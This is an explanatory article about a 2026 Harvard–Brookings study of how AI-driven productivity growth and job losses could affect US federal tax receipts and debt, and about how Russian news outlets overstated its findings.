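# The 2026 Harvard and Brookings warning about AI and tax revenue

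## What was the warning, and who gave it?

In August 2026, two Russian news outlets reported that American researchers had warned about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on public finances. The technology news site CNews wrote in *Гарвард предупреждает* (2026) that scholars from Harvard University and the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, expected AI to raise unemployment and worsen inequality, and saw a risk that tax receipts would shrink. The reports drew on *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), a study by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of the US federal budget over the next 30 years. The study examines four scenarios for AI's effect on the economy. In all four, federal debt ends up lower than officially projected if Congress does not change policy in response.

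That result is in tension with the news reports but does not flatly contradict them, because debt and tax receipts are different quantities. A government runs a deficit in any year when it spends more than it collects, and its debt is roughly the sum of its past deficits. Debt can therefore be lower than forecast because revenue was higher, spending was lower or interest cost less. Economists also measure debt as a ratio to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and this ratio can fall simply because GDP grew.

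### The authors

Karen Dynan is a professor of the practice in Harvard's economics department and at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. She was assistant secretary for economic policy and chief economist at the US Treasury from 2014 to 2017, according to *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, her interview with Harvard's graduate school (Harvard Griffin GSAS) about the study.

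Douglas Elmendorf is a professor of public policy at the Kennedy School. From 2009 to 2015 he led the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates for Congress. He was worried about federal debt before he wrote about AI. In *The Role of Policy Analysts in Addressing the US Fiscal Challenge* (November 2025), he called the debt's path "almost surely unsustainable without significant changes in policy". Annual deficits were running at about 6 percent of GDP, a level the country had otherwise reached only during wars and economic downturns.

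Louise Sheiner, the only author from Brookings, is a senior fellow there and policy director of its Hutchins Center on Fiscal and Monetary Policy. Fiscal policy means a government's decisions on taxes, spending and borrowing. All three authors earned their doctorates at Harvard.

The study starts from the extended baseline of the CBO, Elmendorf's former agency. This 30-year projection of the federal budget largely assumes that current law stays in place. It shows federal debt held by the public, meaning what the government owes to lenders outside itself, rising from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, an increase of 74 percentage points.

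### From a conference to the headlines

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner presented their study on June 26, 2026, at a conference called "The Forces Shaping America's Fiscal Future". The Hutchins Center organized the conference with the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center and an economics institute at the University of Utah. In July the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization that circulates economists' papers for discussion, issued the study as Working Paper 35437. TaxProf Blog reprinted the abstract on July 14 in *Dynan, Elmendorf, and Sheiner on Ai and Fiscal Policy* (2026). The Center Square, an American news service, interviewed Elmendorf about the study the same month.

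Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner then wrote a short version for VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research for a wider public. The trade magazine World Commerce Review later reprinted this column, *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy*. The reprint doesn't include the original date, but the column probably appeared in the second half of July or the first days of August, because it cites the July working paper by number and CNews was using its title by August 13.

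On August 13 the Russian business daily Vedomosti published *Ученые из США предупредили о фискальных рисках развития ИИ* (2026), or "Scholars from the US warned of the fiscal risks of AI's development". Vedomosti added in a subheading that states would have to respond proactively to possible challenges. CNews posted its own report at 14:40 the same day, and its main text opens with Vedomosti's headline and subheading almost word for word. Either CNews worked from Vedomosti or both worked from a common text.

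CNews credits Bloomberg, but the word "Bloomberg" in its report links to CNews's own reference page about the news agency rather than to an article, so readers can't use the link to check the attribution. The VoxEU column is much more likely to be the original source. CNews gives the study's title as "How the development of AI affects fiscal policy", which is close to the column's title and unlike the working paper's. CNews also closely follows the column's summary that the budget effect depends on the size of the income gain, who receives it and how governments react. That sentence isn't in the working paper.

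A different paper with a Brookings label, *Public finance in the age of AI: A primer*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, makes a claim closer to the Russian headlines and could easily be confused with this one. Global Government Forum covered the primer in January 2026 in *AI's displacement of workers necessitates 'ambitious fiscal innovation', says US think tank* (2026), reporting that AI threatens traditional tax bases, the things a government taxes, such as wages, profits or purchases. Dynan and her co-authors cite the primer, but they did not write it, and their scenarios come from separate calculations. Brookings returned to the subject in November with *The forces affecting America's fiscal future* (2026), an overview of new research on what drives the federal debt, with AI as one of several topics.

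### The headline beside the study

The full CNews headline translates as "Harvard warns: AI will bring down tax receipts and sharpen social inequality". The Russian verb, *обрушит*, is closer to "cause to collapse" than to "reduce". The claim is weaker elsewhere on the page. In the photo caption, AI "may" bring receipts down, and in the opening paragraph, states "risk" lower receipts while they spend more on supporting and retraining workers. "Harvard warns" is also imprecise, since two Harvard professors and a Brookings economist wrote the study under their own names.

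Dynan and colleagues write that their scenarios are "not intended to be specific predictions", and they decline to attach probabilities to them because they consider doing so "exceedingly difficult". Dynan opened her interview with Harvard Griffin GSAS by saying "these aren't predictions", and added that nobody knows what economic outcomes the rise of AI will bring.

The study assumes higher unemployment in two of its four scenarios and a more unequal distribution of income in three, then examines what the federal budget would look like. Reporting that these scholars "concluded" that AI will raise unemployment would mistake an assumption for a finding.

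The claim about receipts has no direct counterpart in the column. The nearest passage concerns a future in which all the extra income from AI goes to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the tax rate on this income would be more than 40 percent lower than the rate on income generally. The budget outlook would still improve, though by less than it otherwise would, which is far from a collapse in receipts.

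CNews reports the background figures more carefully. It gives the CBO's path for the debt correctly and notes that the agency already expects AI to add 0.1 percentage point a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP) until 2036. TFP growth is the part of economic growth that more workers or equipment cannot explain. However, CNews says the projection runs to 2060, when it actually ends in 2056. It also presents the advice as meant for governments around the world, although the paper models only the US federal budget.

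Elmendorf and his co-authors warned about the pressure that lost jobs and uneven gains would put on the budget, and about the consequences of being unprepared for them. Elmendorf told The Center Square that they were not showing that faster growth from AI "necessarily makes the budget better off". Such growth can improve the budget if governments take no action on the disruption that AI causes, but he neither expects nor would recommend that. He also said that Congress was "definitely behind" on the subject.

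### Where federal revenue comes from

AI could hurt tax receipts because the US government gets most of its revenue from taxes on work. In the first ten months of fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, the government collected $4,485 billion and spent $6,284 billion, leaving a deficit of $1,799 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July. The receipts break down as follows.

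| Source | Receipts, October 2025 to July 2026 ($ billion) | Share of total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,369 | 52.8 |
| Social insurance and retirement (mostly payroll taxes) | 1,523 | 34.0 |
| Corporate income taxes | 293 | 6.5 |
| Customs duties | 154 | 3.4 |
| Excise taxes | 85 | 1.9 |
| Estate and gift taxes | 34 | 0.8 |
| Miscellaneous | 28 | 0.6 |

Payroll taxes are taxes on wages that fund Social Security, the public pension program, and part of Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Dynan and colleagues note that abolishing them would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 percent. These taxes apply only to earnings, not to dividends, rent, increases in share values or company profits. The Social Security portion also stops at a maximum level of earnings, so a raise for someone already above that limit brings in no extra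 Social Security tax.

The individual income tax is broader. It covers wages, interest, dividends, gains on the sale of assets and the profits of businesses that are not corporations, so the table does not show how much of the total depends on pay. Withholding, the tax that employers deduct from paychecks and send to the government, is a better indication. In the first seven months of the fiscal year, withheld income and payroll taxes came to $2,228 billion out of total receipts of $3,320 billion, or 67 percent, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026).

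This measure is rough. It overcounts by including some tax withheld from pensions and by ignoring the refunds that many employees later receive, but it also leaves out the self-employed, who pay their taxes directly. It agrees with *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a brief for the research organization RAND, which estimates that taxes on labor bring in two-thirds of federal revenue.

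Economists divide national income into a labor share, which workers receive as pay, and a capital share, which owners receive as profit, interest, rent and similar income. If AI let companies produce more with fewer employees, the capital share could grow at the expense of the labor share. Each dollar that shifted would leave the payroll tax base and fall under the tax rules for capital income. Whether total tax receipts fell would also depend on how much national income grew.

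Tax revenue also depends on who receives the income, because the federal income tax is progressive, meaning that it takes a larger fraction of higher incomes. Dynan and colleagues quote CBO estimates of average tax rates in 2022, which count income, payroll, corporate and excise taxes together as a share of total income. The average rate was 20.6 percent for all households and 25.9 percent for the fifth of households with the highest incomes. A dollar of extra income therefore tends to bring in more tax when a rich household receives it, unless it is a kind of income that the tax code taxes lightly.

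### Why capital income often bears less tax, or bears it later

Much of the income from shares, land and private businesses comes as capital gains, which are increases in the value of an asset. The income tax applies to a gain only when the owner sells the asset. This delay, called deferral, is worth a lot of money to the owner.

Suppose someone invests $100 in shares that grow by 7 percent a year for 30 years, and gains are taxed at 20 percent. If the investor paid the tax every year, the shares would grow by 5.6 percent a year after tax, to about $513. If the investor pays only when selling, the shares grow to about $761. The tax on the $661 gain is about $132, which leaves $629, equivalent to a return of 6.3 percent a year after tax. Deferring the tax cuts the effective rate on the annual return from 20 percent to slightly under 10 percent, although the official rate is unchanged.

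An owner who never sells an asset can avoid income tax on its gain entirely. The taxable gain is the sale price minus the asset's basis, which is normally what the owner paid for it. When the owner dies, the law resets the basis to the asset's value at that date, a rule known as stepped-up basis. If an heir sold the shares in the example at once, for $761, no one would ever owe income tax on the $661 gain. A separate estate tax applies to large fortunes, but together with the gift tax it supplied less than 1 percent of federal receipts in the Treasury's figures.

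Businesses also benefit from fast write-offs. A company pays tax on its profit after deducting its costs. It would ordinarily deduct the cost of a long-lasting machine gradually over the machine's life, but US law lets companies deduct the cost of much equipment immediately. For example, suppose a profitable company pays the 21 percent corporate tax rate and needs a 7 percent return to justify an investment. It buys a $100 machine, deducts the whole price and saves $21 in tax that year. A year later the machine has brought in $107 and is worn out. The company owes 21 percent of that $107, or $22.47, which at 7 percent interest is worth $21 a year earlier. In present value, the Treasury has collected nothing from the investment.

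The 7 percent in this example is a normal return, just enough to make the investment worthwhile. If the machine had brought in $150, the other $43 would have been a supernormal return, which economists also call economic rent. The tax bill would then have been $31.50, worth about $29.44 at the time of purchase, giving the Treasury a net gain of $8.44. Immediate deduction therefore spares normal returns from tax, while supernormal returns are still taxed. Dynan and colleagues use CBO estimates that new equipment earning only a normal return will face a tax rate of around 6 percent in the coming decade. The rate will be roughly 21 percent, after the next few years, for commercial buildings and other structures, whose cost businesses generally deduct over a much longer period.

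Capital income can be taxed twice, because a corporation pays 21 percent tax on its profits and its shareholders can then owe tax on the same money when they receive dividends or sell their shares. For a very profitable company whose shareholders pay promptly, the two taxes together can exceed what a well-paid employee owes on the same amount of wages. But many shareholders delay paying, and pension funds and university endowments, which own many of the shares, pay little or nothing.

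## How does the study turn AI into budget figures?

Dynan and colleagues combined two sets of figures that CBO had already published, rather than building a new model of the economy. One is the extended baseline, which gives the path of the debt if AI does no more than CBO already expects. The other comes from CBO's May 2025 report, *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, in which the agency changed its assumptions in eight different ways, including faster productivity growth, and recalculated the debt each time.

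Dynan and colleagues calculated how much each part of the budget changed in that test and applied the same proportional change to the newer baseline. For example, if faster productivity growth had changed Social Security spending relative to GDP by 3 percent after 20 years in CBO's test, they would have changed the 2046 figure in the current baseline by 3 percent. The method is easy to check, but it assumes that the budget still responds to growth as it did in the 2025 test, which CBO ran before Congress passed that year's large tax and spending law.

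### The baseline

The table below shows the baseline as a percentage of GDP. The figures for 2026 and 2036 come from the budget outlook that CBO (2026) published in February. Those for 2056 come from a separate Brookings budget update and from *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, an analysis by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits. The primary deficit is the deficit excluding interest payments.

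| Percent of GDP | 2026 | 2036 | 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.5 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Total spending | 23.3 | 24.4 | 27.9 |
| Deficit | 5.8 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Net interest | 3.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Primary deficit | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Debt held by the public | 101 | 120 | 175 |

The primary deficit is slightly smaller in 2056 than in 2026. The whole increase in the annual deficit comes from interest, as the government borrows to pay interest on its earlier borrowing. The study's results therefore depend heavily on interest rates.

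The baseline already includes some growth from AI. CBO expects AI to add 0.1 percentage point a year to TFP growth, which would make the economy 1 percent larger by 2036 than it would be without AI, Fortune (2026) reported. The agency has not published a figure for later years. All the gains in the study are in addition to this assumed growth.

The baseline follows current law, so temporary tax cuts expire on schedule. Brookings points out that the outlook would be worse if Congress extended them, as it often does. CBO finished the projections before the Supreme Court struck down some of the administration's tariffs. Its February estimate of the 2026 deficit was $1.9 trillion, but by August its monthly figures pointed to $2.1 trillion, according to *Federal budget deficit on track to surpass $2T this fiscal year* (Revell, 2026). Such changes would raise or lower the debt in every scenario,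 so they affect the study's debt level for 2056 more than the difference AI makes to it.

### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Added TFP growth per year | Job losses | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years, compared with baseline | Debt in 2056, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A rising tide lifts all boats | 0.5 point | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income | 16 percent higher | 39 points lower (136 percent of GDP) |
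| 2. Inequality increases | 0.5 point | None | Workers and owners of capital in the top quintile | 16 percent higher | 49 points lower (126 percent) |
| 3. Jobs are lost and new jobs emerge | 0.5 point | Unemployment rate up 1 point, labor force participation rate down 1 point | As in scenario 2 | 16 percent higher | 49 points lower (126 percent) |
| 4. Capital wins amid permanent job displacement | 1 point | Unemployment rate up 2 points, labor force participation rate down 4 points | Owners of capital in the top quintile | 35 percent higher | 49 points lower (126 percent) |

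The top quintile is the highest-income fifth of households, and the labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Only the last two columns are results. The rest are assumptions, which Dynan and colleagues chose because researchers and the public were already discussing such outcomes.

The job losses also have almost no effect on the debt figures, because the authors assume that the missing work still gets done. In scenario 3, about 3 million people at any given time are out of work or have left the labor force because of AI, roughly 2 percent of a labor force of 170 million. The people who keep their jobs make up for the missing work, perhaps by working longer hours or by becoming more skilled with the help of AI. GDP therefore follows the same path as in scenario 2, and so does the debt, which the authors did not estimate separately. In scenario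 4, additional machines and software do the missing work.

If nobody made up for it, GDP would be lower and the debt would fall by less. The study acknowledges this for scenario 3 but gives no figure. It also leaves out the extra benefits the government would pay to people without jobs. The identical results for scenarios 2 and 3 are therefore not evidence that mass layoffs would cost the Treasury nothing.

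In scenario 2, richer households pay a higher average tax rate, which improves the result. Growth is much faster in scenario 4, but the lighter taxation of capital income cancels the benefit. Scenario 1 has neither of these tax effects, so it shows most clearly how growth changes the budget.

### From productivity to GDP

In scenario 1, AI raises annual TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector to 1.6 percent, from the 1.1 percent that CBO projects on average over 30 years. This sector, which excludes farms, government, nonprofit organizations and households, produces about 75 percent of GDP. AI therefore directly raises annual growth in the whole economy by 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38 percentage point.

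An extra 0.38 percentage point of growth a year would compound to a GDP about 12 percent above the baseline after 30 years. The study arrives at 16 percent because higher productivity also encourages investment. When the same machine produces more, companies buy more machines, which raises output further. GDP is about 5 percent above the baseline after one decade, 10 percent after two and 16 percent after three, equivalent to about half a percentage point of extra growth each year.

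The extra 0.5 point of TFP growth is five times what CBO expects from AI in the coming decade, and it lasts three times as long. CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8 percent a year after inflation through 2036, according to AEI, a Washington policy institute, so growth in scenario 1 would still be only about 2.3 percent.

### From GDP to debt

The debt-to-GDP ratio changes from one year to the next according to a simple formula:

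debt ratio next year = debt ratio this year × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + GDP growth rate) + primary deficit as a share of GDP

Suppose that debt is 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate and the growth rate are both 4 percent, and the primary deficit is 2 percent of GDP. Interest and growth cancel out, so the primary deficit raises the debt ratio to 102 percent. If growth speeds up to 4.5 percent and nothing else changes, the ratio rises only to about 101.5 percent. But if the interest rate also rises to 4.5 percent and the primary deficit stays at 2 percent of GDP, the ratio rises to 102 percent again because the higher interest offsets the faster growth.

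Dynan and colleagues describe four channels through which faster growth acts on this formula. The first two, revenue and noninterest spending, determine the primary deficit. The third is that growth makes existing debt smaller relative to GDP. A given amount of debt is about 14 percent smaller relative to GDP in an economy that is 16 percent larger. The fourth channel works in the opposite direction, because faster growth generally raises the government's borrowing rate. The government pays the higher rate on new borrowing at once and on old debt as it is refinanced.

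Together these channels lower the projected debt in 2056 from 175 percent of GDP to 136 percent. The 39-point difference breaks down as follows.

| Source of the improvement | Percentage points of GDP |
|---|---|
| Noninterest spending falls relative to GDP | 30 |
| Revenue rises relative to GDP | 2 |
| Existing debt shrinks relative to GDP, after subtracting higher interest costs | 7 |

The third figure is small because CBO expects TFP growth and interest rates to rise by roughly the same amount, about half a point each, so their effects nearly cancel, as in the example above.

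If GDP is 16 percent higher and revenue keeps its share of GDP, revenue in dollars is also 16 percent higher. The 2 points measure only the additional effect of a rising share. That share rises because Congress has tied some income thresholds in the tax code to inflation and left others fixed, so as people's real incomes grow, more of their income falls into higher tax brackets. CBO's test put this effect at just 0.14 percent of GDP after 30 years, which would bring the total increase in revenue to about 17 percent.

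Spending contributes so much because tax receipts grow with the economy while much of the spending does not. The gap in any one year is modest, but if noninterest spending is lower by an average of about 1 percent of GDP a year, the debt ends up roughly 30 points lower after 30 years.

### Why spending lags behind the economy

Social Security is the clearest case, because the lag is written into law. When people retire, the program calculates their first benefit from their past earnings, adjusted for the growth of average wages. After that, the benefit rises only with prices. Someone who retires in 2036 in scenario 1 would start with a benefit roughly 5 percent higher than in the baseline, because wages would be about 5 percent higher by then. Twenty years later, that benefit would still be about 5 percent higher, while workers would earn 16 percent more than in the baseline. Total Social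 Security spending rises as new retirees replace older ones, but more slowly than GDP.

Spending on the health programs lags mostly because of how CBO projects it. In the long run, CBO assumes that Medicare spending per person rises with GDP per person plus an extra amount, because health costs have tended to grow faster than the economy. But when it tests faster economic growth, it leaves Medicare spending unchanged for the first ten years, and spending never catches up. CBO treats Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and the related program for children in a similar way. Faster growth also lifts some families out of poverty, so fewer people qualify for these two programs.

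CBO assumes that growth has no effect on Affordable Care Act health insurance subsidies, food assistance or veterans' benefits. Dynan and colleagues think this probably overstates spending slightly, because growth would leave fewer people poor enough to need help.

The study departs from CBO's method only on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year, which pays for defense, research, transport and much else. In its 2025 test, CBO assumed that faster growth would not raise this spending at all for 30 years. The study rejects that assumption as an unconvincing picture of current policy. It instead lets discretionary spending rise with inflation for ten years, then shift over five years to growing in line with GDP. This spending was 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025. By 2056 it would fall to 4.5 percent under the study's method and 4.0 percent under CBO's. The debt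 therefore improves less than it would under CBO's method.

### Why the gain may be "partly illusory"

The result therefore depends on Congress letting much of the government shrink relative to the economy for 30 years. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would, and say the improvement may be "partly illusory". They point out that federal revenue, nondefense discretionary spending, and benefit programs other than Social Security and the major health programs have shown no trend relative to GDP over the past six decades. Defense spending has shown none for three decades. Congress has cut taxes and raised spending often enough to keep these parts of the budget roughly in line with the economy, even though the rules would have let them drift.

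The study does not estimate how much of the 39 points would disappear if Congress went on in this way, but its breakdown allows a rough upper limit. If all noninterest spending kept pace with GDP, the 30 points from spending would disappear and the debt would reach about 166 percent of GDP in 2056, not far below the baseline. If revenue also kept a constant share of GDP, the debt would reach about 168 percent. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the historical pattern does not cover the major health programs or Social Security, where the lag follows from the law. A closer estimate is not possible because the study does not break down the 30 points by program.

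Whether Congress should let spending lag is a separate question, and the paper presents both sides. Some people think public benefits should guarantee a minimum standard of living, which doesn't have to rise whenever other people get richer. On this view, a retiree whose benefit keeps up with prices has lost nothing, and may have gained from rising share prices. Others think need is relative, so retirees who fall far behind workers have a fair claim to more. There is a similar dispute over public services. Spending a smaller share of GDP on them could be sensible restraint, but teachers, nurses and soldiers become more expensive to hire as pay rises elsewhere, so a budget that grows only with inflation would buy less of their work.

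History gives some reason to expect pressure for more spending. Higher medical costs would raise the premiums that older people pay for Medicare's coverage of doctors' services, and past increases in health insurance costs have tended to lead to larger public subsidies. Greater wealth has not made budget choices easy so far. According to the study, the median American's income, after inflation, is more than 50 percent higher than half a century ago, yet public support for higher taxes or lower benefits is quite limited.

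### How much depends on interest rates

The study tests one other assumption, that faster growth leaves interest rates unchanged. Debt in 2056 would then be lower still, at about 124 percent of GDP instead of 136. Rates could hold steady if AI attracted a lot of foreign money to the United States, since a larger supply of lending keeps rates down. The study also describes the opposite case, in which companies borrow so much for data centers and power plants that rates rise by more than CBO expects, but does not estimate its effect on debt.

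In September 2026, CBO later provided an estimate for higher interest rates in general, at the request of Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. If rates gradually rose to 1 percentage point above the baseline, debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from Merkley's office. That is 47 points above the baseline, more than the 39-point gain in scenario 1.

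Interest rates have been higher than CBO assumed. Its February projections had the ten-year Treasury rate averaging 4.1 percent in 2026, but the rate was 5.2 percent on September 24. One day's rate is weak evidence about the next 30 years, and AI is only one of several causes of the higher rates. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, lists heavy borrowing by AI companies alongside the strong economy, high oil prices, expected rate increases by the Federal Reserve and the size of the federal debt. The timing could still be awkward for the Treasury, because the borrowing for AI comes first and most of the productivity gains would come later.

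According to the same article, CBO director Phillip Swagel said at a conference in October that it was "probably not plausible that growth alone will stabilize our fiscal trajectory", because growth also raises Social Security benefits and interest rates. When asked, he roughly estimated that the economy would have to grow 5 to 6 percent a year after inflation to hold the debt ratio steady. Growth in Scenario 1 is far below that pace, and the debt ratio still rises by 35 points over the 30 years.

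### What the study leaves out

Dynan and colleagues name three outcomes they chose not to model. In one, AI has only small economic effects, so the budget would look much as it does in the baseline. Public resistance could slow AI's spread, and they cite a Pew survey in which 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. AI might also just replace earlier sources of growth. Output per person in the United States has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even as many important technologies arrived.

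In another scenario the study doesn't model, AI helps people outside the top quintile most, for example by letting less educated workers do tasks that used to require more training, and inequality falls. In the last, productivity rises, the gains are widely spread, and many people use their higher pay to work less. The authors expect that both outcomes would create less demand for new policies than the scenarios they modeled.

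The study also has no scenario in which AI eliminates many jobs while adding little to growth, because all four have TFP growing at least half a point faster than CBO projects. Tax receipts would be most exposed in that case, since wages would fall without a larger economy to make up for the loss. The study comes closest with a remark that debt would decline by less in scenario 3 if nobody replaced the lost work.

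The authors mention a possible shortage of demand but leave it out of Scenario 4. Rich households save a larger share of their income than others do, so if they received all the gains, consumers might not buy everything the economy could produce. The authors also assume that job losses arrive at a moderate pace, and they acknowledge that faster losses would be more disruptive. The study does not cover AI's immediate effects, the regulation of AI, international trade, or state and local budgets.

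The study does not say whether the government should borrow more or less because of AI. Economists often approach such questions by imagining a planner who weighs the welfare of present and future generations. If AI will make future Americans much richer, the planner might let people today consume more and save less. But AI could also raise the return on investment, which would be a reason to save more. Households and companies would also change their own saving. The authors conclude that this kind of analysis gives policymakers no clear guidance on the deficit.

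The official baseline that the study starts from will soon change. Swagel said that CBO's next economic forecast, due in early 2027, would incorporate the agency's views on AI and show stronger growth, though not enough to solve the deficit problem. If CBO raises its estimate of AI's contribution, the baseline will include part of the improvement that the study now counts as extra, so the 39 points will no longer measure the same thing.

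## Would tax receipts fall?

The CNews headline that AI will bring down tax receipts could mean three different things:

- Receipts fall in dollars, so the Treasury collects less than it would have collected without AI.
- Receipts rise in dollars but fall relative to GDP, because the economy grows faster than revenue does.
- Receipts rise by less than the same growth would have brought in if workers and owners had shared it in the usual way.

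The government would have less money only if tax receipts fell in dollars. A fall relative to GDP would still strain the budget if the public expected spending on pensions, schools and defense to keep pace with the economy. In each case, the right comparison is with the same year without AI, because inflation and ordinary growth will push revenue in 2056 far above today's level almost regardless of what AI does.

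The tax rates that the study uses for the extra income are more useful than its debt figures for judging whether receipts would fall. The debt figures can't settle the question because most of the improvement in scenario 1 comes from spending.

### Why gains for the rich raise revenue

In scenario 2, GDP is 16 percent higher after 30 years and all the extra income goes to the top quintile. Dynan and colleagues therefore apply the top quintile's average tax rate of 25.9 percent to this income instead of the 20.6 percent that households pay on average. The Treasury collects $5.30 more on every $100 of extra income than it would at the average household rate.

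The gap between the two rates comes mainly from the individual income tax. In 2022 this tax took 17 percent of income in the top quintile, according to CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026). In the lowest quintile the rate was minus 10 percent, because many families received tax credits larger than the tax they owed. The top quintile paid 70 percent of the federal taxes that CBO counted. The richest 1 percent of households received 18 percent of income and paid 27 percent of those taxes.

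Two effects work in the other direction. More earnings would be above the Social Security maximum, so payroll tax revenue would be lower than if everyone had received a raise. Families outside the top quintile would also get no richer, so fewer would lose eligibility for Medicaid and the children's health program. Dynan and colleagues assumed that the fall in spending on the two programs, relative to GDP, would be one-third smaller than in scenario 1. They did not model these benefits in detail.

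On net, debt in 2056 is 49 percentage points of GDP below the baseline, compared with 39 points in scenario 1. A rough calculation gives a similar 10-point difference. The extra income averages about 7 percent of GDP over the 30 years, and 5.3 percent of that is a little under 0.4 percent of GDP a year. This adds up to about 11 points, before accounting for the smaller savings on health programs.

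Recent history suggests that the effect is real. CBO found that every income group's average tax rate was lower in 2022 than in 1979. Yet the rate for all households together was 20.6 percent in 2022, just below its average of 20.9 percent for the whole period. One likely reason is that income moved toward households with higher tax rates, as the top 1 percent's share of income doubled from 9 to 18 percent. Scenario 2 holds tax rates at their 2022 levels for 30 years, but the same figures show that rates can fall over time. If Congress cut taxes for high earners again, as it did in 2017 and 2025, some of the extra revenue would disappear.

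### The tax rate on income from capital

All the gains in scenario 4 go to owners of capital, so the authors needed a separate tax rate for capital income. They estimated one from published figures and their own assumptions.

| Type of income or adjustment | Tax rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| New investment that earns only a normal return | 10 |
| Existing assets and supernormal returns | 28 |
| Average, if half the income is of each type | 19 |
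| After an allowance for tax evasion | 15 |

The 10 percent is a rough average of CBO's estimates of about 6 percent for new equipment and about 21 percent for new structures. It implies that equipment makes up a little under three-quarters of the investment. These figures are marginal effective tax rates, which the Congressional Research Service (CRS) defines as the share of a prospective investment's return that goes to taxes over the investment's life, in present value.

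Existing assets and supernormal returns are taxed twice. The corporate tax takes $21 of every $100 in profit, leaving $79. Shareholders then pay another $7 under the paper's assumption of an effective 9 percent tax on their gains, leaving $72. The combined rate is 1 − (0.91 × 0.79), or 28 percent.

The official top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), but Dynan and colleagues use 9 percent to allow for owners who delay selling or leave their assets to heirs. If shareholders paid the full 23.8 percent on each year's gains, the combined rate would be about 40 percent, higher than the 37 percent top income tax rate on wages.

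The 9 percent figure comes from taking one-third of the top quintile's 25.9 percent. This is an odd starting point, since the 25.9 percent includes payroll and corporate taxes as well as taxes on gains. But the choice makes little difference. One-third of 23.8 percent would be about 8 percent, and the combined rate would be 27 percent instead of 28.

The other assumptions matter more. The paper gives no evidence for the even split between the two types of income or for the size of the evasion allowance, which alone lowers the rate from 19 to 15 percent.

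The 10 percent rate on new investment may overstate the rate on AI investment. CRS found that tax rates are lowest on intangible assets, which include software, and next lowest on equipment. AI companies spend heavily on software and computer chips. The 2025 tax law also restored the immediate deduction for equipment and extended it to factories, which cut the rate on manufacturing structures from 23.5 to 1.9 percent, according to CRS's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*.

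The even split could instead understate the share of supernormal returns. If a few companies came to dominate AI and earned very large profits, these returns would make up most of the income, and the tax rate before evasion would be closer to 28 percent.

### Twice the growth, the same debt

In scenario 4, GDP in 2056 is 35 percent above the baseline. If the top quintile received the extra income as a mix of pay and profit and paid 25.9 percent tax on it, debt that year would be 94 percentage points below the baseline, at 81 percent of GDP, which is lower than today. With a tax rate of 15 percent, debt would be only 49 points below the baseline, the same as in scenario 2. The lighter taxation of capital therefore leaves debt 45 points of GDP higher after 30 years.

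The tax rates in these two results differ by 10.9 percentage points and the debt differs by 45 points, so each percentage point of tax lowers debt by about 4 points. Without the allowance for evasion, debt would be about 65 points below the baseline instead of 49. The rate would have to drop to about 3 percent for debt in scenario 4 to reach the baseline. Debt can therefore stay below the baseline even when the government collects very little from the new income, because so much spending lags behind GDP.

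The paper misstates how far the capital tax rate is below the average. It describes 15 percent as "42 percent lower than the overall average tax rate of 25.9 percent", but 25.9 percent is the rate for the top quintile. The overall average is 20.6 percent, and 15 percent is 27 percent below that. Dynan and colleagues repeat the comparison in their VoxEU column, which puts the tax rate on capital income more than 40 percent below the rate on income generally.

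The slip does not affect the debt figure. The calculation for scenario 4 starts from scenario 2, which already taxes the extra income at 25.9 percent, so a 42 percent cut is correct. But the slip makes capital income look more lightly taxed, relative to the average household's income, than it is in the study's own numbers.

### Receipts in the four scenarios

The study doesn't report total revenue for scenario 4. The table below is an illustration and isn't from the study. It applies the study's tax rates to an economy with $100 of income and $20.60 in federal tax before AI adds anything.

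| Scenario | Extra income ($) | Tax rate on extra income (percent) | Total tax ($) | Increase in tax (percent) | Tax as a share of income (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0 | n/a | 20.60 | n/a | 20.6 |
| 1 | 16 | 20.6 | 23.90 | 16 | 20.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 16 | 25.9 | 24.74 | 20 | 21.3 |
| 4 | 35 | 15 | 25.85 | 25 | 19.1 |

Receipts rise in dollars in every scenario, and they rise most in scenario 4. That is also the only scenario in which they fall as a share of income, from 20.6 to 19.1 percent. At the old average rate, the government would have collected $27.81 from the larger economy, about $2 more than it does in this scenario. If spending grew as fast as income, the deficit would widen by about 1.5 percent of income, even though the Treasury would be collecting a quarter more money.

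Payroll tax revenue would do worse than total tax revenue, because none of the extra income in scenario 4 is earnings. If payroll tax revenue stayed at its baseline level in dollars while GDP grew by 35 percent, it would shrink by about a quarter relative to GDP. The scenario also assumes that 6 percent fewer people work, so payroll tax revenue would probably fall in dollars too. A headline about the taxes that fund Social Security would therefore have been more accurate than one about tax receipts in general.

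### What if existing wages turn into profits?

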